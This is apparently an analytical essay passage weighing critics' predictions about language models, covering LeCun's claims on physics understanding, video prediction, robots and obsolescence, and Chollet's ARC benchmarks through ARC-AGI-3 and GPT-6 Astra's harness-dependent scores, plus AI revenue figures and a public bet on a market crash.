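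### Spotting impossible events in video

Researchers test a model's understanding of physics by showing it videos of events that could or could not happen. In an impossible video, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. The model is asked a question about each video, and if the question is yes-or-no, random guessing scores about 50% on average.

*IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark of this type that uses computer-generated scenes, found that nearly all the models it tested performed close to chance. Only recent multimodal language models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which take images or video as well as text, did noticeably better. The paper attributed the poor results to trouble with longer clips, higher frame rates and short-term memory.

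They also acknowledged that the models receive a limited number of frames, so the models don't see what a person sees. If a clip runs at 30 frames per second and the software passes on one frame per second, a ball could vanish for a third of a second without the model receiving a frame that shows it missing. In that case, understanding physics would not help the model notice.

A month later, *Pixels to Principles* (2025) tested multimodal models on *IntPhys 2* and GRASP, another benchmark of simulated videos. Most scored at or below chance on GRASP. A small version of the open model Qwen 2.5 VL reached 51.5% when it wrote out its reasoning first. It would take more than 4,000 yes-or-no questions to distinguish that score from guessing with 95% confidence.

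When asked to describe a GRASP video, the largest models often left things out or described things that weren't there. The GRASP paper suggests that the models don't properly connect images with the text they write, which makes their low physics scores less surprising. A model that misreports what moved can't judge whether the movement was possible, whatever it may know about falling objects. The scores therefore depend on both vision and physical reasoning, and a low score doesn't show which one failed.

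LeCun's view that language models lacked this ability was broadly right for the models of mid-2025. However, many of the models in these two studies were small, and better systems have come out since, so the scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 perform.

### Whether video prediction is "completely intractable"

LeCun went further at Davos in January 2025, in a session that the World Economic Forum published. He said that understanding the physical world the way language models handle text would require a system to learn to predict video, which "turns out to be a completely intractable task". He added that the techniques behind language models "do not apply".

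His reason was that a network can score every word in a vocabulary but not every possible continuation of a video. A small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible frames has about 473,000 digits. The number of plausible continuations also grows as the system predicts further ahead.

Language models don't list every possible text either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer has 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible versions, but the model chooses one token at a time. This also works for video if a program first converts small patches into tokens from a fixed list. Google's VideoPoet, a language model announced in December 2023, generated video this way. OpenAI's Sora, first shown two months later, instead starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a clip appears. Both existed before LeCun spoke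 at Davos.

LeCun could fairly reply that producing a plausible clip is easier than predicting what will happen. A video generator needs only one continuation that looks right, while a robot deciding whether to pull a tablecloth needs to know what will probably happen to the glasses. Good-looking video can also be physically wrong. When OpenAI introduced Sora, it acknowledged that the system did not correctly model basic events such as glass breaking.

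His own approach predicts a compressed description of the next clip instead of its pixels. The system learns descriptions that make this prediction easy, so it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact pattern of ripples on a pond. This may well be a more efficient way to learn physics, but that doesn't make it impossible to learn physics by predicting pixels.

The Davos claim is false as worded, because systems built with language-model techniques were already generating continuations of videos. The narrower claim that such systems will never learn dependable physics is still open. Testing it would require comparing a system's predictions with what happened in real recordings, and LeCun did not propose such a test.

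### Robots

LeCun's comparisons with animals and children are mostly about action. In 2022 he said that no AI system had as much common sense as a house cat, which has about 800 million neurons. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* records that by March 2024 he was saying AI could not learn to fill a dishwasher or drive a car the way people do. At Davos he said again that no robot could do what a cat can, though he thought the coming decade might be the decade of robotics.

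He explains the gap with the example of driving beside a cliff. A teenager knows without trying it that turning the wheel towards the edge would send the car over, because she can imagine it happening. A system that learns only by trial and error, with no model of the world, would have to go over the cliff thousands of times before it learned to avoid it. He thinks this is why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice while a machine needs vastly more.

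People are also poor judges of which tasks are hard. LeCun noted that top Go players once thought they were two or three stones short of perfect play, and that programs later showed the gap was nine or ten. Reacting when a stranger opens a car door feels easy only because evolution has prepared us for that kind of problem.

LeCun's statement in the 2022 interview that "we don't have self driving cars" was literally false, because Waymo was already carrying passengers in parts of Phoenix in cars with no driver. His comparison with the teenager still held, because Waymo's cars relied on detailed maps, many sensors and far more than 20 hours of driving data.

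For other robots, the closest thing to a language model is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represented a robot arm's movements as strings of tokens, so one network could predict both words and actions. This shows that language-model methods can control a robot to some extent, but not that they can handle physical situations as well as a cat, or a child at the sink.

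A fair test of the dishwasher claim would put a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, with ordinary breakable dishes and no remote operator, and count how many loads out of a hundred it finished without damage. A company's video of one successful load is much weaker evidence, because viewers can't tell how many attempts came before it. Mistakes are also more serious in a kitchen than in software, because a robot that drops a glass can't undo it.

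In January 2025, LeCun said that robots could not do what a cat can, and he was right at the time. His prediction that the methods behind language models will never produce such a robot is still open, because he gave no deadline and nobody has proved that these methods can't.

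## The claim that language models cannot handle problems unlike their training data

Tests such as LeCun's question about a pushed table lose their value once the question may have been in a model's training data. Kambhampati's group scrambled the words in Mystery Blocksworld for the same reason. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built a theory of intelligence around this problem and published a set of puzzles that memorization should do little to solve. ARC Prize has since tested new models on three versions of the puzzles, so his claims can be checked against an unusually good record.

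### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. People are right to think a strong human chess player is clever, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with an ability that would work on other things too. A chess program's strength, however, may come entirely from the people who wrote it.

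He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its starting knowledge and amount of practice. To compare a person with a machine, a tester picks tasks both can learn and a skill level both can reach, checks that they start with similar knowledge, and sees which needs less practice. If one player reaches club level at a new board game after 50 games and another after five million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even if the second later wins every match between them. Training a model on more text could therefore make it much more skilled without making it more intelligent.

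### The puzzles

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, whose original version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has an average of about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, and one input grid without an output. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and draw the missing output with every cell correct. Here is a made-up puzzle of the same kind, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell.

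| Row | Example 1: input | Example 1: output | Example 2: input | Example 2: output | Test: input | Test: correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 7 0 | 0 7 0 |
| Middle | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 0 0 6 | 0 0 6 | 0 0 2 | 0 7 2 |
| Bottom | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 6 | 0 0 0 | 0 7 2 |

Each coloured cell extends down to the bottom edge. Filling the whole column would also fit example 1, but not example 2, where the top right cell stays empty. The test grid has two coloured cells and each example has one, so copying an example won't work.

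Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Solving them requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist, how to count to about ten, and what symmetry is. He kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles private. In June 2024 he told Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that average people scored about 85%. Patel pointed out that those people were workers on an online platform and might not be typical.

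In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC did not seem approachable by any existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning. He was right at the time, and GPT-3 scored zero on the public puzzles the following year. He also suggested that a program with human-level scores on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few examples. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it with the 1970s hope that progress in chess would carry over to other abilities.

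### What Chollet claimed in June 2024

In the interview Chollet described a language model as a "big interpolative memory" that stores millions of small programs picked up from text, fetches the one that fits the question and applies it to new values. He granted that this counts as reasoning on one definition. He thought models could not put together a new program for a problem that none of the stored ones fits. His example was a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. He said models could manage a shift of three or five, which are common in online examples, but would fail at nine, although the method is the same for any number.

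He concluded that larger pretraining runs would add skill but not intelligence, and that a model given something truly novel, like an ARC puzzle, "will fail". There he also called language models an "off-ramp" from the path to general intelligence and blamed OpenAI for setting the field back.

He was more careful about whether a language model would solve ARC than people who repeat the claim tend to be. He was "pretty skeptical" that one would score 80% within a year, but said it might happen. Asked whether that would mean the field was on track for general intelligence, he said "Quite possibly, yes", provided the developers hadn't trained the model on material designed to anticipate the test. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted to truly new tasks.

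Patel's best counterexample was Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary in its input. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. That answer is unsatisfying because a critic can give it after any success, and nobody can search trillions of tokens to check. But he also accepted that if models could put together even simple new programs, they should be able to solve ARC, a claim that can be tested.

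They also disagreed about how hard it would be to add deliberate reasoning to language models. Patel's friends in the field thought it fairly straightforward and expected developers to do it within a couple of years, probably through reinforcement learning. Chollet thought it was "the very hard and unobvious part".

### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

GPT-4 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. The researcher Jack Cole had scored 35% with a tiny language model. He trained it on millions of generated puzzles, then trained it a little more on the examples in each test puzzle before it answered. Chollet told Patel that the score fell to 1 or 2% without that last step.

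In December 2024, six months after the interview, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a semi-private set of 100 puzzles, using six samples per puzzle at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it scored 87.5% at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle. A person would do a puzzle for about $5.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3's score a genuine breakthrough. He wrote that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", the inability to recombine knowledge while working on a problem, and that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced the same result. He didn't think o3 was a general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score under 30% on the harder version of the benchmark he was preparing, while a smart person would score over 95%.

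OpenAI had trained the tested model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. This seems a minor objection, because Chollet published those puzzles for practice, and 300 is far fewer than the millions of generated puzzles he had called training on cheating. The model OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

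### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires the solver to combine several ideas in one puzzle. The Decoder reported that the large plain models GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 scored 0%, and that o3 scored 1 to 2%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that the best entry in that year's competition, which limits entrants' computing power, scored 24%.

By mid-2026 the results looked very different. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists prices for Opus 4.8 on both older tests, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the scores for Opus 5, its successor.

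| Test | Who took it | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average people | before June 2024 | about 85% | about $5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | mid-2026 | 92.0% | $1.04 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | A smart person (Chollet's estimate) | December 2024 | over 95% | – |
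| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, as released | 2025 | 1–2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | mid-2026 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | – |

The cost of getting a good score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of several thousand in about a year and a half. The exact factor is uncertain because ARC Prize has revised its estimate of o3's cost more than once.

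### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, changing the format from static grids to small turn-based games. The player receives no instructions and has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's report on its previous competition, lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the abilities that the static grids had not tested.

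The scoring is unusual. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a completed level earns

(human actions / model actions)<sup>2</sup>

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs 40 actions where the human needed 20 gets 25%. The human figure at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. People solved all 135 games, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. Low scores can come from clumsy play as well as from failure. But ARC Prize planned to stop a model at five times the human count, and a level finished just inside that limit earns 4%, so averages under 1% mean that the models finished very few levels.

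Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the next scores as 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He was struck that a model helping to settle open mathematical problems did so badly at games that most people pick up quickly. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the launch. Astra also scored 99.9%.

### Two scores for one model

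Both of Astra's scores come from tests that ARC Prize ran on the same set of games. The tests differed in the harness, the software that passes each game state to the model and carries out the move it chooses. The harness also determines how much of the model's earlier work is in its next input.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model writes notes and chooses which to keep, but loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI offers for its own models. One feature keeps the hidden reasoning between moves, and another, called compaction, condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are below with the cost of a whole run.

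| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The argument had begun in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claimed that the official harness had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and reported 38.3% with reasoning kept and compaction on. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, rather than the three times in the title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as answering that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are off limits. He accepts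 general settings that any customer can use if the company reports them and the cost.

The first half of that rule has a good reason behind it. In ARC Prize's work with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't. Most of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the makers.

OpenAI led its September announcement with the figure 99.9%, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the start of general intelligence to about the time of this model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed that figure to a harness rather than the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that many researchers objected to the adapter as proprietary scaffolding that rival developers can't use.

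The 62.7% score is better for ranking companies because every model gets the same conditions, but the adapter's score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The adapter lets the model keep its train of thought from one move to the next, as ARC Prize's human players could, and doesn't supply rules or strategies. Chollet's July rule allows both features.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. For this comparison, ARC Prize's baseline was the median player among those who finished the level, which is easier to beat than the second-best of ten players. ARC-AGI-3 launched with 135 games, 25 of them public, so the semi-private set has at most 110, and the 99.9% run cost at least $170 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

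### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra generally intelligent

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a given move always has the same effect, so they leave out much of what makes ordinary life difficult. ARC Prize accepts that Astra met the standard the test was meant to set, and is now considering tests of open-ended innovation.

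Its caution is consistent with what Chollet wrote about o3. He said then that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, how AI does on new tests matters more than how it did on the last one. OpenAI defines general intelligence in terms of economically valuable work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) observed in late October that the ARC scores leave open whether that definition has been met.

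### New puzzles or a new kind of puzzle

Astra's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only retrieve stored answers. The model worked out rules nobody had told it and recorded them in a shorthand it made up for each game, such as an instruction to extend one mechanism to length three and then retract another to two. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added modules for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. This looks a lot like building new programs, which Chollet had said models couldn't do.

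The scores don't show how unfamiliar the games were to Opus 5. Nobody had seen the private games, but developers had seen the format and 25 public examples. The Decoder noted that Opus 5 was the first of Anthropic's main models developed after those were public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, which gives this suspicion some support. On one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

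*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection to Chollet's whole approach, arguing that a definition tied to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. The objection is stronger against his tests than against his definition, which covers any skill a person can learn.

Models scored close to zero whenever ARC Prize introduced a new version of its test, and scored high only after developers had time to prepare. A critic could cite this pattern in support of the claim, but ARC Prize designs each version to be easy for people and hard for AI, so the first models to take it were likely to fail. Marcus and Davis's prompts had the same bias. A fairer test would use new kinds of problem chosen without first checking which ones models get wrong.

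### What the plain model lacked

Before o3 appeared, Chollet told Patel that language models don't learn anything while answering, and that the way forward was to combine them with a search over possible programs. After o3, he said the new models did this, with written reasoning serving as the program. He was guessing, because OpenAI had not published the system's design, but the results fit his guess fairly well. The survey of ARC research found that the best entries in 2025 proposed a solution, tested it and revised it until it worked. ARC grids suit that method because a proposed rule can be tested by whether it reproduces the examples.

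o3 scored 75.7% with six samples, and going to 1,024 added only 12 points, so repeated sampling alone doesn't explain its score. Most of the gain over GPT-4o must come from how OpenAI trained o3 and how long it reasoned in each attempt, which averaged about 55,000 tokens. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, which suggests that long deliberation before every move is not essential. However, OpenAI trained Astra to reason, and it could still build up notes over many moves, so this isn't a result for a plain model.

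### Chollet's later position and the verdicts

Chollet has changed his view of the systems built on pretraining, though not of pretraining itself. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder reported that year that he credited recent progress to models that adapt while solving a problem. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said after GPT-6 Astra that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and he brought forward his forecast of general intelligence.

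The claim that language models cannot handle problems unlike their training data held for the plain models in these tests. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-3 but still scored zero on ARC-AGI-2, as Chollet's argument implied. If "unlike" means new problems of a known type, the results of reasoning models refuted the claim, first on ARC-AGI-1 and then on both later versions. Whether models can learn an unfamiliar type of problem as efficiently as people do is still open.

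He doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but o3 did so in six months, if it counts as a language model. He gave no probability and allowed that it could happen, so the error is small. ARC Prize also admits it was wrong to expect, before launching ARC-AGI-3, that people would still need fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

The remark that OpenAI set the field back by five to ten years cannot be checked, because nobody can observe how research would have gone without the company. OpenAI itself produced o3 that December, though, which is some evidence against the remark.

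## The claim that language models would be obsolete within a few years

Chollet called language models a detour but accepted that they could become more useful. LeCun went further and predicted that people would stop using them within a few years, whereas most of the critics' claims had no deadline.

### What LeCun said at Davos

On 23 January 2025, at the *Debating Technology* session in Davos, an audience member asked whether researchers had any clear idea where AI would be in five years. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, LeCun, who was still at Meta, said the shelf life of large language models was "fairly short", "probably three to five years", and continued: "I think within five years, nobody in their right mind would use them anymore." The next sentence is garbled in the transcript: "It is not as kind of the central component of any AI system."

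Press reports joined the two sentences and gave the broken part as "at least not as the central component". That is probably what LeCun said, since the transcript has other obvious slips, such as "financial model" where he must have meant "foundation model". With this qualification, his prediction would still be right if language models survived as one part of a larger system, perhaps turning another program's conclusions into sentences. Otherwise, he predicted that sensible people would give up language models altogether, and a single popular chatbot in 2030 would prove him wrong.

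Later in the session LeCun said of language models, without qualification, that "they're not going to be with us five years from now", so a bad transcript doesn't fully explain the stricter version of the claim. He also predicted, more mildly, that a new kind of architecture would emerge within three to five years, and said the timing depended on his own team's plan succeeding.

His range runs from 23 January 2028 to 23 January 2030, and only the later date can refute him.

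### Whether the date has moved

LeCun reportedly said in June 2026 that language models would be obsolete within another five years, which would move his deadline to mid-2031. The public accounts of that month do not confirm it. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* describes his interview at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, and gives no date for obsolescence. He said that language models were useful, even superhuman at translation and some coding, but offered no path to human-level intelligence. Without his exact words, it is fairer to judge him by the earlier deadline of January 2030.

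His other recent forecasts vary. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* summarises a podcast in which he predicted that the industry would recognise the change of paradigm by early 2027. That is earlier than any date he gave at Davos, but recognising the change is easier than completing it. He sounded more cautious in a lecture in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that within five years, or by April 2031, researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. The forecasts don't contradict each other, but it would be odd for everyone to abandon language models before LeCun was convinced that he had found the right path.

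He has also become more positive about what language models can do. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him telling Wired that they "are probably going to become even more useful" wherever writing code can help. Interviewed in *AI for the Real World* by Gamble, one of his company's investors, he agreed that today's models are useful and have a market. In Seoul in October 2026, he said they do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world. IT之家's report on the speech, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), mentions no deadline.

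"Even more useful" is hard to reconcile with nobody sensible using them four years later. He now stresses that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, a claim that commercial success cannot refute. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) described this view as more or less a consensus, but argued that language models are here to stay whether or not they lead to superintelligence.

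### Users, revenue and spending

Use of language models has grown since the Davos session. By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and 5 million paying business users, up from 3 million three months earlier (Fortune, 2025). *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before (McKinsey, 2026).

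CNBC reported that OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025. Most of the other revenue figures are annualised, usually by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this gives a much higher number than its revenue over the past year.

| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | end of 2025 | $20 billion | the company |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | $25 billion | press report |
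| OpenAI | September 2026 | near $70 billion | unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | $1 billion | the company |
| Anthropic | end of 2025 | $9 billion | press report |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $14 billion | the company |
| Anthropic | end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | one unnamed source |

None of these figures is audited. The $70 billion comes from Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) and is especially doubtful because The Business Times had reported only a little over $40 billion about seven weeks earlier. Reuters reported the latest Anthropic figure. Even if the OpenAI and Anthropic figures are far too high, both companies' revenue has grown several times over since LeCun spoke.

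Spending is weaker evidence, because it shows what managers expect and they could use many of the same chips to train a different kind of AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Investment on that scale also makes profit harder to reach. A sceptic quoted by Fortune in 2025 calculated that the industry would need $480 billion of AI revenue to earn its target return. If the required revenue has risen in line with spending, it is now about $850 billion. The latest reported revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $135 billion. Investors could lose heavily even if hundreds of millions of people keep using the products.

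The leading systems are also still language models, as far as their makers disclose. Without its model, Claude Code's harness can open files and run commands, but it can't decide what to write in the files. LeCun could argue that the model is no longer central to such a product because nearly all the code belongs to the harness, but what the harness can do without the model is a better test.

### AMI Labs and the JEPA models

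LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns a piece of video into a list of numbers that describes it. A second network, the predictor, takes that list and tries to produce the list for the next piece, or for a hidden part of the same one. Training reduces the distance

‖predictor(encoder(x), a) − encoder(y)‖

where x is what the system has seen, y is what comes next, and a is the action that someone took in between, if the recording includes one.

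The encoder could make this distance zero by giving every video the same list of numbers, but then the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. They often prevent it by computing the list for y with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the training step does not adjust directly. Language models avoid the problem because the text fixes the correct next token, so the network can't make its task easier by changing the answer.

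The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then used under 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it to predict the effects of actions. To move a robot arm, the system gets a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It replans after each movement. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar settings.

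That is impressive for so little robot data, but the task is narrow. V-JEPA 2 needed an attached language model to answer questions about videos. This arrangement fits the press version of LeCun's prediction, in which a language model is one part of a system, but nobody has shown that the arrangement can replace a chatbot or a programming assistant.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to pursue the idea. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, reported that Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the medical software company Nabla, would run LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, and that Nabla would get first access to its models. In March 2026 AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). Brown University's account of his lecture presents this as a sign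 that investors are starting to agree with him. But Nvidia, one of AMI's backers, earns most of its income from chips for the kind of AI that LeCun wants to replace, so its investment may simply be a hedge.

AMI has published little that outsiders can check. 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reported that Pascale Fung of AMI argued at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026 that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate images, which is a claim about design rather than a test result. TechCrunch complained in September about how little world model companies disclose, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

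The forecasting company FutureSearch's median estimate for AMI's first public release is May 2028. It gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the best language models on a real benchmark by 2028. It also notes that LeCun has indicated AMI may have no product for about five years, which would be around the end of 2030, counting from the company's founding. For his Davos prediction to come true, AMI would have to succeed sooner than he indicated, or another company would have to succeed first.

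Other companies and institutes are building world models too. In November 2026, an Abu Dhabi university released PAN 2, an open-source system that takes a scene and a written action and generates a video of what might happen next. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that PAN 2 predicts changes in an internal description, as JEPA does, but also generates the video. The first PAN, from 2025, used a language model to make those internal predictions. ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* reports that the company General Intuition raised more than $650 million in a year to train models on recordings of video games. One of them simulates a four-player match of Rocket League, a car-football game, at 20 frames a second. The company has so far opened its models only to selected partners in games, simulation and robotics.

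No leading chatbot, search tool or programming assistant is known to have replaced its language model with one of these systems. These systems are mostly aimed at tasks that language models were not doing well, such as controlling robots.

### Predictions of commercial failure

A financial crash would not by itself make language models obsolete. Investors in early railways and internet companies lost fortunes, but people kept taking trains and using the internet. In June 2026, LeCun himself warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raised their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Higher prices could prevent that without any change of architecture.

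Gary Marcus suggested that OpenAI might come to be seen as the WeWork of AI. WeWork, which rented out office space, reached a valuation of $47 billion in 2019 and filed for bankruptcy in 2023. OpenAI's rising valuation doesn't refute the comparison, because WeWork's valuation also rose before it collapsed. Revenue growth is better evidence against it, though WeWork's revenue grew too. To make the comparison testable, Marcus would have needed to say how far OpenAI's value would fall and by when.

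A public bet made in 2025 was much more precise. Two members of an online forum, both of whom expected AI to develop gradually, disagreed about whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. They agreed that a crash meant at least two of these three events:

| Company | Threshold for a crash | State of play |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Revenue below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026 | $13.1 billion in 2025; about $3.3 billion in the first two months of 2026 |
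| Anthropic | Revenue below $400 million in 2025 or 2026 | Above it in 2025; about $1.5 billion in the first two months of 2026 |
| Nvidia | Data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion in any quarter from the third of 2025 to the last of 2026 | $89.0 billion in the quarter ending July 2026 |

The figures for early 2026 are estimates from annualised revenue. The pessimist would receive $25,000 if a crash came and pay $5,000 if it didn't, so he would break even if the chance of a crash were one in six. He put the chance at about one in four, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. His opponent put it at 4%, for an expected gain of $3,800. The pessimist later lowered his estimate to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss.

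The bet was effectively over by early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed their thresholds for both years, so two of the three events could no longer happen, and the winner asked for payment. The original forecast of one in four has a Brier score of 0.0625, and the forecast of 4% has a score of 0.0016.

The result is weaker evidence about an AI bubble than it seems. OpenAI could have lost every customer in March 2026 without meeting its condition. The pessimist also thought a crash would most likely hit investment while subscriptions largely held up, and the terms did not measure investment directly. He expected the crash by 2029, so his wider forecast is still open.

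### What would have to happen by January 2030

LeCun's words at Davos support three tests, which differ a great deal in difficulty.

| Version of the prediction | What would bear it out by 23 January 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible people no longer use language models | Chatbots and programming assistants built on them have lost nearly all their users | Use and revenue are growing |
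| Language models are no longer the central component | The most used AI products still do their main job when someone removes the language model, or use it only to put results into words | No leading product is known to pass |
| A new architecture has emerged | Outsiders can test a system of a different design, and it does valuable work that language models can't | Early results in robotics and simulation |

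People will disagree about how the middle test applies to hybrid systems, such as a model pretrained on text that is then given a world model for planning. A reasonable rule is to go by which part makes the decisions. LeCun wins if the world model chooses the actions and the language model only reports them, and he loses if the language model calls the world model as a tool. He should also lose if the leading products are ordinary language models trained on more video.

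None of the three versions of the claim has been settled yet. The strict version is very likely to fail, because hundreds of millions of people would have to change their habits in little more than three years, and LeCun now expects language models to become more useful. The version in the press reports could still come true, but no known product is close to replacing a language model at its main job. The mildest version has the best chance, because the first clear success could come from robots while people keep using chatbots.

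Marcus's WeWork comparison is unscorable. The prediction of a crash by the end of 2026, on the terms of the bet, is refuted.

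## Defenders' forecasts of what larger pretraining runs alone would achieve

The boldest forecast from defenders of language models was that developers would only need to make pretraining larger. It grew out of measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), for which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on up to 23 billion tokens. Most of the group, including Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI.

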